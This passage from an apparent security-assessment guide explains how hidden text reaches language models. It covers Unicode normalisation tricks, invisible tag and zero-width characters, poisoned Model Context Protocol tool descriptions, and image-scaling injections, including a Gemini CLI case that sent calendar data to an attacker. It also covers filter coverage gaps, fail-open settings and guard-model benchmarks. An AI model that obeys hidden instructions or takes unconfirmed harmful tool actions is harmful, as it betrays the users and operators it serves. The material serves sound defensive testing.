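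Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens without changing the tokenizer's merge rules, by replacing a glitch token's id with other ids that spell the same text. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens and caused no failures among normal ones. The more obvious repair, deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token, fixed 36.82% of them on Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% on Qwen3.8-27B, but raised the total failure rate on both models. For instance, deleting the rule for "rastructure" broke "Infrastructure", which the tokenizer builds from it.

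### When components count tokens differently

Replacing ids in this way changes the input's length by up to eight tokens per replacement, so any program that still counts with the original tokenizer will undercount. Token counts can also disagree for more ordinary reasons. LangChain's *from tiktoken encoder* documents a function that splits documents into pieces of limited length and counts tokens with GPT-2's encoding by default. A developer who keeps the default but sends the pieces to another model is counting with the wrong encoding.

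A disagreement over token counts becomes a security fault when a limit depends on the count. Suppose a gateway accepts up to 4,000 tokens and counts a marker as one token, while the inference engine splits it into six. A message with 1,000 markers passes the gateway as 1,000 tokens but reaches the engine as 6,000. The engine may reject it, or cut the prompt to fit and lose the operator's instructions or the user's question. Quotas based on the gateway's count would also understate the load. A filter with its own tokenizer may cut off the text at a different point than the model does, and a customer cannot easily check a bill based on someone else's count. Someone with access to the server could create a mismatch deliberately, because tokenizers are plaintext files that are easy to edit, as NVIDIA points out.

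To find these faults, an assessor can send the same bytes to every component that counts tokens and compare the totals. The samples should include English prose, non-Latin scripts, emoji, code and control-token markers. Where the totals differ, the assessor can take an input just below each limit, put a different canary string at each end, and check whether both strings reach the model.

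## When does preprocessing show the model something a person did not see?

An employee who opens the freight contract sees a page on a screen, while the model receives bytes that other programs have often changed on the way. The two versions can differ because a screen draws nothing for some characters that the model still receives, or because software rewrites text or shrinks an image after the person has looked at it. An attacker can use either difference to give the model an instruction that the person doesn't see.

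### One word, five spellings

Unicode, the standard for representing nearly all the world's writing, assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores each code point in one to four bytes. A font supplies the glyph, the shape on the screen, and different code points can produce the same glyph. For example, "é" has its own code point, U+00E9, but an ordinary "e" followed by the combining accent U+0301 looks identical. Text from PDF files sometimes contains a single code point, U+FB01, in place of the two letters "fi".

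Unicode defines four normal forms so that programs can compare such spellings. NFC combines a letter and its accent into one code point where one exists, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same, respectively, but also replace variants such as ligatures, superscripts and full-width letters with plain characters.

A document might spell the French word "défilé" with a single code point for the first "é", the "fi" ligature, and a separate accent on the last "e".

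| Form | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 6 | 10 |
| NFC | 5 | 9 |
| NFD | 7 | 11 |
| NFKC | 6 | 8 |
| NFKD | 8 | 10 |

If the retailer wants to keep its next show secret, it might have an input filter block any document that contains the word in its eight-byte spelling. A document with the ten-byte spelling doesn't match, so the filter lets it through. If the next program applies NFKC, it converts the word to the eight-byte spelling, and the model receives the word that the filter was meant to block. Running NFKC before the filter prevents this, as long as no later program rewrites the text.

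Length checks have the same weakness. The Arabic ligature U+FDFA becomes 18 code points under NFKC, so a message can pass a character limit and then grow well beyond it.

### What normalisation leaves in place

Several kinds of misleading character survive all four normal forms. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen. Some mark where a line may break, and others, called joiners and non-joiners, control whether neighbouring characters connect. The tag block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains invisible counterparts of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so a document can contain a whole English sentence that a reader cannot see. Unicode created the block to label the language of a text and later deprecated that use, but the code points remain valid.

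Look-alike letters are visible but easy to mistake for one another. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in most fonts, but normalisation keeps them distinct because they are different letters. A supplier's name with one Cyrillic letter looks right to the employee but does not match the name in the company's database.

Direction controls exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and often appear beside English. They change the order in which characters appear on screen but not the stored order, which the model reads. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) credits the security researchers Boucher and Anderson with showing that such controls can hide vulnerabilities in source code from a human reader.

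### Whether models follow invisible text

Whether hidden text does harm depends on how the model responds to it. Graves measured this in March 2026 with 30 trivia questions. Each question contained an invisible instruction to give a wrong answer, written in either zero-width characters or tag characters. In some conditions, the system prompt revealed that hidden characters were present or explained how to decode them. Each model ran with and without a tool for executing Python code. The table gives the percentage of outputs, across all cases with hidden text, that contained only the hidden answer.

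| Model | Without code tool | With code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8 | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 | 51.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 20.6 |

The tool helps because the model can write a short program to convert the hidden characters into ordinary letters, and the compliant answers typically contained such a program. Testing the model as a chatbot is therefore not enough to approve it for an agent that runs code.

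But these averages overstate what the freight supplier could do. Six of the eight hidden-text conditions included a hint in the system prompt, which the supplier can't write. Without hints, compliance was at most 1.1% for models without the tool and between 0% and 11% for models with it. With the most susceptible combinations of hints and tools, compliance reached 98% to 100%. Graves interprets the hinted results as measuring capability and as relevant mainly to an attacker who can also influence the surrounding prompt, for example through a tool's description.

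The type of hidden character also mattered. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed 69% to 70% of the instructions hidden in zero-width characters and almost none of those hidden in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 followed all the tag-character instructions and 48% to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suspects that differences between the tokenizers explain this, but did not inspect them. A test that uses only one type of character could miss a vulnerability.

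When the prompt told the model to ignore all previous instructions, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% on Claude Opus 4 and rose from 43.7% to 59.6% on Claude Sonnet 4. But every case with that wording also included full decoding rules, while the averages without it apparently include cases with no hint, so Sonnet's increase may reflect the extra help. The fall on Opus is more convincing because it happened despite that help.

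The study tested only single exchanges with five models from two companies, and both companies have since released newer models. Consumer products can also behave differently from the same companies' APIs. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, the security company FireTail found that hidden characters affected Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but not ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. A product may remove the characters before its model receives them, which would explain why Claude was unaffected in FireTail's test but decoded hidden text through the API.

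Google told FireTail that this was not a security bug, because the attack "can only result in social engineering". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nonetheless classified it as an incident in *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025). Google's view is easier to defend for a chatbot that only writes answers than for an assistant that can send email or run code.

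### Approving a tool without seeing all of its description

Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which a server sends each tool's name, description and input schema to the agent's software. The software typically shows the user some of this information once, for approval, and then gives it to the model on every turn. The protocol does not require what the user sees to match what the model receives.

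Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, built a malicious server and a client that communicate through the real protocol. The server planted instructions in eight ways, including in descriptions, parameter defaults and error messages. All eight reached the text that an agent would pass to its model. A simple keyword check missed four of them, even after NFKC normalization. Only the instructions written in tag characters inside a description were also invisible in the approval view, where a reviewer would have seen just "Formats code neatly."

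This last result is almost true by construction, because Rashidi simulated an approval screen by removing invisible characters from the text instead of testing one from a product on the market. The experiment therefore shows what happens if a client doesn't display tag characters, but not how many clients behave that way. It also didn't include a language model, so it couldn't measure how often a model would obey the hidden instructions. Three Python server libraries gave the same outcomes, which suggests that the gap is in the protocol. However, the paper counts 32 matching results, while three libraries and eight techniques would give 24.

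The problem can also occur without special characters. In one of the eight cases, the server sent a harmless tool description for approval, then a poisoned one the next time the client requested it. The protocol did not require the client to ask the user for approval again. A server can announce that its list of tools has changed, but this only prompts the client to fetch the list again. Rashidi recommends that clients store a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved definition and ask the user again whenever the definition changes.

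### How shrinking an image changes its content

Many services shrink large images before giving them to a model. Each pixel in the smaller image is a weighted sum of pixels in the larger one, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x values are the original brightnesses and the w values are weights that the resizing algorithm sets and that add up to 1.

Nearest-neighbour reduction shrinks an image by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest. When it reduces an image from 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 512 by 512, it keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. Anyone who controls those pixels, about 6% of the original, therefore determines the entire reduced image. A person who looks at the original mostly sees the other 94%.

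Bicubic downscaling computes each new pixel from a block of 16 original pixels, which it weights unequally. With one common set of cubic weights and no smoothing beforehand, the four middle pixels have a weight of about 0.32 each, or 1.27 in total, and the 12 around them total −0.27. Small changes to the middle pixels can therefore alter the downscaled image far more than the original.

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* demonstrated an attack on commercial products in August 2025 that hid an instruction in a picture until the service shrank it. The security company's researchers hid the instruction in dark parts of the picture by brightening the pixels that most affected the shrunken version. They first had to work out which algorithm each service used to shrink images, because software libraries implement the same method differently. They sent test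 images with checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges, and examined the distortions.

In the main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. The assistant then sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The theft depended on both the hidden text and the default Zapier configuration, which set trust=True and so let tool calls run without confirmation. Trail of Bits also reported successful injections through Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent product. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the original high-resolution picture, while the model received the reduced one.

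The post shows that the attack works on these products but gives no success rates. Neither the post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a reply from Google or Genspark. Google's remark about social engineering was about hidden text characters, not images. Google's undated *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a component of its agent's defences designed to require explicit confirmation before high-impact actions. If it works as described, this component addresses the automatic approval in the calendar demonstration, but a user could still see a different picture from the one the model receives.

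### What later image studies add

The Trail of Bits findings led to a Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), which raised the same concern about audio conversion and dithering, a technique for imitating colours with patterns of dots. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan, 2025) describes an automated attack that adapts its images. The attack succeeded 84.5% of the time across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

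A later study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), gives a more cautious picture. The researchers generated 300 images of textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, with an instruction worked into the pattern. They counted a success when a model failed to report the instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it after the image was reduced. The average success rate over four commercial models was 58.75% at 64 × 64 pixels, roughly the size of a desktop icon. It fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128, 6.85% at 224 × 224 and 5.60% at 336 × 336.

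Agents also rarely acted on the hidden instructions they read. In a test with web pages, an agent based on Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00% (12 of 300), compared with 2.33% (7 of 300) in the baseline condition. GPT-4o had a similar pattern, with harmful actions in 3.67% of cases.

The 2025 attack may still work despite these low figures. Trail of Bits tailored images to each product's exact algorithm, whereas Zhao and colleagues assumed no access to a product's preprocessing and hid their text in large shapes that survive averaging. Zhao and colleagues also measured what models could read at full size, and they don't claim that people would overlook the text. Their results limit what an attacker can expect from a general-purpose image, but an assessor still has to test the product against tailored ones.

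### Repairs and their costs

A sound approach for text is to normalise it once on arrival and give the same result to the filter, the reviewer and the model. NFC seldom changes meaning, but NFKC can. If a contract promises delivery "within 30 days" and has a superscript footnote mark 1 after the number, NFKC turns the 30 into 301. An operator can avoid this by keeping an NFC copy for the model and making an NFKC copy for comparison. The filter then has to check both copies, and it can pass any suspicious difference to a reviewer. Treating every difference as an attack would block harmless PDFs with ligatures and much Japanese text with full-width characters. If a later program decodes or converts the text, the check has to run again, in line with Schwarz's advice to treat transformed content as untrusted until it has been reclassified.

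Normalisation does not remove invisible characters, so an operator must decide whether to delete, reject or display them. Deleting them all is simple but damages legitimate text. The emoji for a woman technologist consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it becomes two separate pictures. Persian spelling uses non-joiners inside common words, and several Indian scripts need joiners to select the right letter shapes. Even tag characters are still used, in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales.

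Graves therefore recommends looking for the patterns that hidden messages produce instead of banning broad categories of characters. In that study, a 12-character instruction took 96 zero-width characters in a row, which ordinary writing has no reason to contain. A rule could accept a single joiner between emoji or between letters of a script that uses it, and flag long runs. Such a rule would miss a message spread thinly through a long document, so it cannot replace limits on what the model may do.

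Rejecting text that contains invisible characters suits fields with a narrow purpose, such as tool names and account codes. On an approval screen, showing a placeholder for each invisible character is better, so the reviewer knows that something is there. Placeholders make some legitimate text ugly, but this matters less on a screen that people see once per tool.

The corresponding fix for images is to show the user the downscaled picture. Trail of Bits recommends this for every transformation, including in command-line tools and APIs. But a preview helps only if someone looks at it, and nobody does when an assistant reads thousands of scanned invoices overnight. Trail of Bits prefers to avoid downscaling and limit the dimensions of uploads. This would be inconvenient for the retailer, because an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch measures about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. With a limit of 1,024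 pixels, employees would have to shrink their scans themselves, which might make small print illegible, but they would see the same picture as the model.

Switching to a different resizing method is less dependable. A method that gives every pixel in a block the same weight would weaken an attack that relies on a few influential pixels, but not one that uses large shapes. In a separate test on 100 images, Zhao and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 67% to 69% of the time after averaging, blurring, JPEG compression and similar treatments, compared with 68% without them.

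Zhao and colleagues had better results with ScaleGuard, a detector that compares the full-size image with nine reduced versions and rejects it if text appears consistently only in the small ones. It reduced successful attacks from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 clean images. When the attacker adapted to the detector once, ScaleGuard still lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. Each image requires ten readings, and they do not report how much delay this adds. With only 70 clean images tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%, which would be a nuisance in a busy service. The absolute attack rates also depend on how success is judged. Under a stricter judge that required an exact match, the rate was 15.7% without a defense and 5.7% with ScaleGuard.

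None of these checks finds everything, so restricting what the model can do without permission matters more than detecting hidden text. Trail of Bits most strongly recommends that text inside an image never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. The same rule would limit the damage from an invisible sentence in a contract. It interrupts users sometimes, and it works only if the confirmation describes the action itself, for example by showing an email's recipient and content.

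### Comparing what each component received

An assessor with access to the servers should record the input at every point where a program changes it or a person looks at it. For text, the record should include the exact bytes and code points, because a log viewer may hide the same characters as the approval screen. For images, it should include the file the client uploaded, the file the model received and whatever the user saw. The following inputs are harmless and test for most of the failures above.

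| Test input | What to compare | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "défilé" with the mixed spelling in the first table | Code points and bytes at the filter and the tokenizer | The filter checked a different form from the one the model receives |
| A sentence followed by an invisible label such as "TEST 7" | The reviewer's screen and the tokenizer's input | The label arrives and the screen gives no sign of it |
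| A joined emoji, a Persian word with a non-joiner and the Scottish flag | The text before and after cleaning | Cleaning has altered legitimate text |
| A tool description that changes after approval | The client's behaviour at the next listing | The new description reaches the prompt without a new approval |
| A large image with fine stripes, circles and a visible test label | The upload, the preview and the model's copy | The preview shows the original although the model receives a reduced copy |

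The first input reveals which normal form was applied because each form gives it a different combination of code point and byte counts. If the filter's log shows 6 code points and 10 bytes while the tokenizer's shows 6 code points and 8 bytes, a program between them has applied NFKC.

Checking whether hidden text reaches the model and checking whether the model obeys it require separate test oracles. As with forged markers, one run per version is normally enough to check arrival, but obedience varies between runs. To measure obedience, the assessor can hide a canary instruction, repeat the test, and include controls with no hidden text and with the same instruction in plain view. The controls show whether the model can do the task and whether the scoring works. In Graves's trivia test, Claude Haiku 4.5's score on questions without hidden text fell from 82% to 62% when it had the code tool,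 largely because automatic matching misjudged wordy answers. A random string is easier to score than a word that could appear in a normal reply.

The canary tests should cover zero-width and tag characters separately and run with the tools that the production system offers. They should place the text where the attacker could, without hints that the attacker could not supply.

On a closed service, the assessor can adapt the token-count test for control markers by sending the same sentence with and without a run of invisible characters. Equal counts suggest that the service deletes the characters before tokenization, and a higher count suggests that they reach the model. For images, the patterns that Trail of Bits used can reveal whether a service resizes its input. The company's open-source tool Anamorpher can then produce an image with a harmless test label that becomes readable only when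 the image is shrunk in a particular way. If the model repeats the label, the assessor should check which version of the image the user saw and whether the same text could have triggered a tool call without confirmation.

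## Why do a filter and the model read the same request differently?

A filter is a separate program from the model, and the two seldom receive the same input. When the retailer's employee asks about the freight contract, the model gets the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation, the supplier's page and the question. The filter may get only the question, or everything except the end of a long file. It may also use a classifier with little training in the contract's language. Even if the filter correctly classifies the text it received, much of the model's input can go unchecked.

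### How filters work

The simplest filters compare text with a list of words or patterns. They take very little compute, and an engineer can see exactly why a rule fired. But they match only spelling, so a rule against an insult also blocks a complaint that quotes the insult.

A small classifier is a language model with perhaps a few hundred million parameters, the numbers set during training. It returns a score for each category it was trained to detect, such as hate speech or prompt injection, instead of writing text.

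A generative guard model is a chat model trained to write a verdict. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes one with 600 million parameters. Its chat template contains a fixed policy, then the conversation, then a line that names the message to classify. The guard compares the scores of two possible next tokens, "safe" and "unsafe", and returns the one with the higher score. The same base model, prompted but not trained as a guard, missed 87% of harmful requests on one test set and 93% on another.

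A generative guard also shares problems with chat models. It has its own tokenizer and template, so the tests for forged control tokens apply to it too. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's template silently drops any system message from the application, so an operator who writes a custom policy in that message gets verdicts based on the developer's policy instead.

Some output filters read only the reply, and others read the whole exchange. A reply such as "Yes, that amount is enough" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Reading the exchange takes more computation, because each check includes the conversation so far. Test results for one arrangement may not hold for the other. Oblakov and colleagues obtained all their headline results on replies without giving the guard the request, although they recommend including it in deployment. They tested both arrangements on the replies in one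 English benchmark, and the guard's score changed little, from 0.807 to 0.799.

Commercial services combine several classifiers. Microsoft's filter for models on its Azure cloud grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity, and optional classifiers check for prompt attacks and copyrighted material. Of the thresholds an operator can choose, "low" blocks the most because it flags everything of low severity or above, but Microsoft's guardrail documentation labelled it "least restrictive" in June 2026. An assessor should confirm the setting by sending examples of each severity.

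### Where the two inputs diverge

The table lists the main reasons a filter's verdict may not apply to the model's input, and the configuration detail that reveals each one.

| Source of disagreement | What can happen | What to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The filter splits a word into pieces that it does not recognise | The filter's model family and tokenizer |
| Maximum length | The filter skips or shortens text that the model reads in full | Limits in bytes and tokens, and which end gets cut |
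| Language | The classifier performs worse than its published scores | The languages the provider tested |
| Encoding | A later program decodes text after the filter has checked it | The order of decoding, normalisation and filtering |
| File type | An attachment reaches the model without a scan | Supported types, and the rule for files the filter can't read |
| Conversation history | The filter checks only the newest message | The messages included in each call to the filter |
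| Omitted fields | Documents or tool results go only to the model | The filter's scan points and input tags |
| Streaming | The user receives text before the filter has checked it | The streaming mode |

A study from April 2025 found that deployed filters had missed altered inputs. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that model family, which determines the tokenizer, can predict some classifiers' susceptibility to altered text. The name of the filter's underlying model therefore belongs in an assessor's notes, even when the provider treats it as an implementation detail.

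Length limits are easier to overlook because the filter may return a result that looks normal. Model Armor, a filtering service from Google Cloud, skips any file or text over 4 MB and also has token limits. According to the *Model Armor release notes*, most of its filters return MATCH_FOUND if they find malicious content in an input over the token limit, and SKIP_DETECTION if they do not. The filter for sensitive data returns SKIP_DETECTION for every such input. An application that blocks only on MATCH_FOUND therefore lets through inputs that were not fully checked.

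An operator who runs a guard model has to choose what to cut when a conversation is too long for it. Oblakov and colleagues verified that HiveTraceGuard-Pro runs on inputs of up to 40,960 tokens, while many main models accept far more. They warn that the usual right-side truncation would remove the message to classify, which is at the end of the prompt, and left-side truncation would remove the policy, which is at the start. The operator has to shorten the conversation between the policy and the message instead.

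A filter may support more languages than it was tested on. Microsoft trained and tested its four harm classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Google Cloud tested two of Model Armor's filters on the same eight languages plus Korean. Both companies warn that quality may vary in other languages. If the freight supplier writes in Polish, the retailer has no published figure to rely on and needs to run its own tests.

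The largest gaps come from text that never reaches the filter. As of October 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation stated that the filter checked only the latest user message for harmful content. It checked documents for indirect attacks only if the operator turned that option on and the application put tags around each document. The application also had to escape the document's special characters so that the filter could parse it. Microsoft still required the tags in November 2025. If a developer pastes the supplier's page into the prompt without tags, the filter doesn't check it for hidden instructions, even with the option on. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also lets an application use tags to select which user input its filter evaluates, according to *Use your guardrail with inference operations to evaluate user input*.

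Agents add tool calls and tool results. Microsoft offers scanning for these as a preview feature, but only for agents built in its own service, and only if the operator adds controls for them. An agent's guardrail also replaces the one on its model. Suppose the retailer sets up strict checks on a model, and a colleague then builds an agent on it with a looser guardrail that covers only the user's input and the final answer. The strict checks no longer apply to that agent, and nothing scans its tool results, which might contain the supplier's text.

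Audio and attachments are further exceptions. Microsoft's filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. If the retailer feeds a phone call transcript to its assistant, the filter cannot check the transcript until it enters the next request, and then only if that request puts it in a field the filter reads.

### Streamed answers

When an answer streams to the user, the operator must choose between delaying the text and letting the user see it before the filter has scanned it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models. In the default synchronous mode, the service holds back each piece of the answer until the filter has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background. If the filter finds a violation, the service blocks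 the remaining pieces, but the user keeps those already sent. Asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information.

Microsoft's service has similar modes. Microsoft originally reserved the asynchronous mode for approved customers but had opened it to all customers by April 2026. The warning can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. Microsoft's 2024 documentation describes a running figure, check_offset, for how much text the filter has finished checking. An application can display text at once but wait for this figure to pass the end of a sentence before copying the sentence into an email or a database. Waiting helps because a program usually can't disregard retracted text it has already acted on, though a person reading the text can.

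Turning on streaming can also remove a filter. In August 2025, Google Cloud's built-in integration of Model Armor with Vertex AI covered only non-streaming requests to Gemini models. An assessor should test both modes, even if only one setting in the application's code differs between them.

### When the filter returns no verdict

When a filter is down, slow, over its quota or unable to read the input, a fail-open system lets the request through and a fail-closed system blocks it. During an outage, this applies to every request.

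If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response still has the HTTP success status 200, so an application that checks only the status will not detect the failure. The only sign is an error object in the response with the code content_filter_error.

Gateways have their own settings for this case. LiteLLM, a gateway that can call Model Armor, blocks requests on filter errors unless the operator sets fail_on_error to false. Another setting, skip_unscannable_attachments, lets attachments pass if the request doesn't contain their bytes. Even with that setting on, LiteLLM still blocks documents over 4 MB. Model Armor itself skips them, so the same large contract could be blocked on one route to the model and pass on another. Another gateway, agentgateway, rejects flagged content by default but also has an audit mode, which records the verdict and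 forwards the content unchanged. Audit mode helps operators try out a new filter, but flagged content still gets through until someone switches the mode off.

Ordinary load can trigger these rules. By default, Google Cloud allows 1,200 Model Armor queries per minute for each project. An application that checks both the question and the answer would reach this limit at 600 exchanges per minute. If the application fails open, an attacker can exhaust the quota with a burst of harmless requests and then send a harmful one. If it fails closed, the same burst takes the assistant offline. An operator can reduce the damage by failing closed only for requests that could lead to a tool call, so the assistant can still answer simple questions.

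### Comparing 35 guard models

Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 openly released guards, including their own, on 44 datasets in 19 groups. For each dataset with both harmful and benign examples, they combined a guard's false-positive rate (the share of benign examples it flags) with its miss rate (the share of harmful examples it allows). A guard's overall score is the geometric mean across the groups. The table gives the scores of five leading guards on all 19 groups and on the 16 that use public data.

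| Guard | Parameters | All groups | Public groups | Median delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 8 billion | 0.7641 | 0.7467 | 71.79 |
| SingGuard-2B | 2 billion | 0.7552 | 0.7425 | 53.35 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 0.7432 | 0.7153 | 14.30 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 3 billion | 0.7420 | 0.7281 | 14.71 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 15 billion | 0.7379 | 0.7369 | 63.22 |

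HiveTraceGuard-Pro drops from third place to fifth without the three groups that its own developers wrote and used during development. The order of guards with close scores means little anyway, because each guard ran only once and the gap between third and fourth place is just 0.0012. That is far smaller than the variation of about 0.011 that Oblakov and colleagues saw on one of their tests when they retrained their guard with different random seeds.

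Some test items also appeared in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's training data. The overlap was at least 27.1% for the Russian prompt-injection set, 21.3% for the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English safety benchmark, 10.0% for a set of jailbreak attacks and 3.2% for ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. The guard caught 99.9% of the Russian injections, but Oblakov and colleagues caution against treating that figure as an independent estimate. The English injection set showed almost no overlap, but it contains translations of the same items, and the search could only find duplicates within one language. Removing the overlapping items barely changed most scores. The largest change was on the jailbreak set, where detection fell from 80.6% to 78.4%. Oblakov and colleagues did not audit competitors' training data in the same way, so the comparison can't be fully corrected.

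The very low scores near the bottom of the ranking can also mislead. The larger version of Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for prompt attacks, scored 0.0006, which is a poor guide to how well it detects those attacks. The score is a geometric mean, so it falls close to zero when a guard does very badly on even a few groups, and many of the groups test for kinds of harm that the classifier was never meant to find.

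The error rates are more useful to an operator than the ranking. Across all the tests, the median guard flagged 22.7% of benign examples and missed 22.2% of harmful ones. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer errors, because the tests include many deliberately difficult examples. However, a guard's error rate on one kind of text is a poor predictor of its rate on another. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of unaltered benign requests in its developers' main Russian test, but 40 of 71 safe replies (56.3%) in a set they held back until the guard was final. The replies were role-play continuations of jailbreak attempts, and some were refusals, so the guard may have reacted more to their style than their content.

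On a set of matched examples, altered text raised the guard's false-positive rate from 5.3% to 13.9% and its miss rate from 4.1% to 12.3%. Oblakov and colleagues retrained the guard repeatedly on different mixtures of data, but improving one rate tended to worsen the other.

Guards sometimes fail to produce a usable verdict. The comparison leaves such cases out of the scores, which excluded 24.6% of a dataset for one guard. An application still has to allow or block each case, so the operator should count these failures as a separate outcome.

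A small guard needs modest computing resources. HiveTraceGuard-Pro uses just under 2 GiB of memory for an input of 2,048 tokens. The delays in the table come from runs with one request at a time, so they don't measure performance under load. In another server configuration, HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 32.75 milliseconds, more than double its delay in the table.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the retailer's assistant receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter detects 90% of malicious requests and flags 0.5% of benign ones. This produces 100 × 0.90 = 90 true alerts and 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false ones, so about 1.8% of alerts are true (90 / (90 + 5,000)). At two minutes per alert, a team would need about 170 hours to review them all and find the 90 attacks.

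Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alerts that are true, which would stay below 2% even if the filter caught all 100. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one benign request in 11,000.

A second, slower check on the flagged requests is a more practical improvement. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, 81 true alerts and 250 false ones remain, so about a quarter of the remaining alerts are real. The slower check runs on only 0.5% of the traffic. These figures are optimistic because the benign requests that the first filter wrongly flagged are likely to be difficult for the second check as well.

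Published error rates can also depend on which verdicts count as detections. Some filters can refer a request for further review instead of allowing or denying it. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), one run of a defence has a detection rate of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70% if referrals count as detections. If only outright denials count, the figures are 0.80% and 1.51%. The defence thus denied a larger share of benign requests than of malicious ones. Nearly all of its protection depended on how referrals were handled, so an operator who lets referred requests through while they wait for review would have almost none.

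### Why a second filter adds less than expected

If one filter misses 10% of attacks and another also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% get past both. This is correct only if the second filter is no more likely to miss an attack that the first has missed. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose both filters are weak in the same language, and B misses 80% of the attacks that A misses. Then 8% of attacks (0.10 × 0.80) get past both. In the retailer's million requests, the second filter reduces missed attacks from 10 to 8, not to 1. If either filter can raise an alert, and their false alarms mostly concern different requests, false alerts nearly double to 10,000, and the share of alerts that are true falls to about 0.9%.

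Different guards can fail on the same inputs, partly because developers often start from the same base models and train on the same public datasets. In the comparison of 35 guards, the median guard flagged 90.5% of the benign replies in one Russian test and 58.3% of the benign requests in OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult test of over-blocking. With error rates this high, many guards must be wrong on the same examples, although some of the labels may be debatable. These figures cover only false alarms, and group averages do not show how often two guards missed the same attack.

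Misses can also cluster in one category. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, one configuration of the defence missed 1,355 of 3,479 malicious records, and 62.4% of those misses were in the category labelled "semantic". A better configuration missed only 182, but 70.9% of them were in that same category.

An operator who wants two filters should therefore run both on the same labelled attacks and count the attacks that both miss. Filters that use different information are more promising than two text classifiers from one model family. For example, one filter could read the supplier's page while the other checks whether a proposed tool call concerns the employee's own order.

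### Testing coverage, failures and false alarms

If the filter supports a custom list of blocked terms, the assessor can test its coverage without harmful text. The operator adds a made-up word to the list, and the assessor puts it in each field that could reach the model in turn: the newest message, an older one, the system message, a tagged document, an untagged document, a tool's description, a tool's result and an attachment. The assessor repeats each test with an ordinary word as a control. An application with four routes to the model, such as direct and gateway access, each with and without streaming, needs 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 cases. A case fails if the word reaches the model and no filter has returned a verdict on it.

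This test shows only which text the filter receives. To test the classifier, the assessor needs examples labelled under the operator's policy, each with a benign counterpart on the same subject. Oblakov and colleagues, for instance, matched harmful prompts about drugs with benign ones about pharmacology. Without these pairs, a filter that blocks every mention of a subject would appear to work perfectly. The assessor should include the languages, lengths and file types that the application accepts, and place some labelled passages late in a streamed answer.

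Every stage should log whether its filter ran, what text the filter received, and whether the filter allowed, blocked, edited, referred or skipped that text or returned an error. Otherwise an assessor can credit the filter with a refusal that came from the model. The log should also identify the policy in force. On Azure, the deployment property raiPolicyName contains the name of the assigned guardrail, which an assessor can compare with the one the operator believes is active.

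Failure tests belong in a separate test environment. The assessor stops the filter, delays it beyond its time limit, exceeds its quota, makes it return a malformed verdict and sends a file just over the size limit. After each test, the assessor checks whether the request reached the model and whether anyone received a warning.

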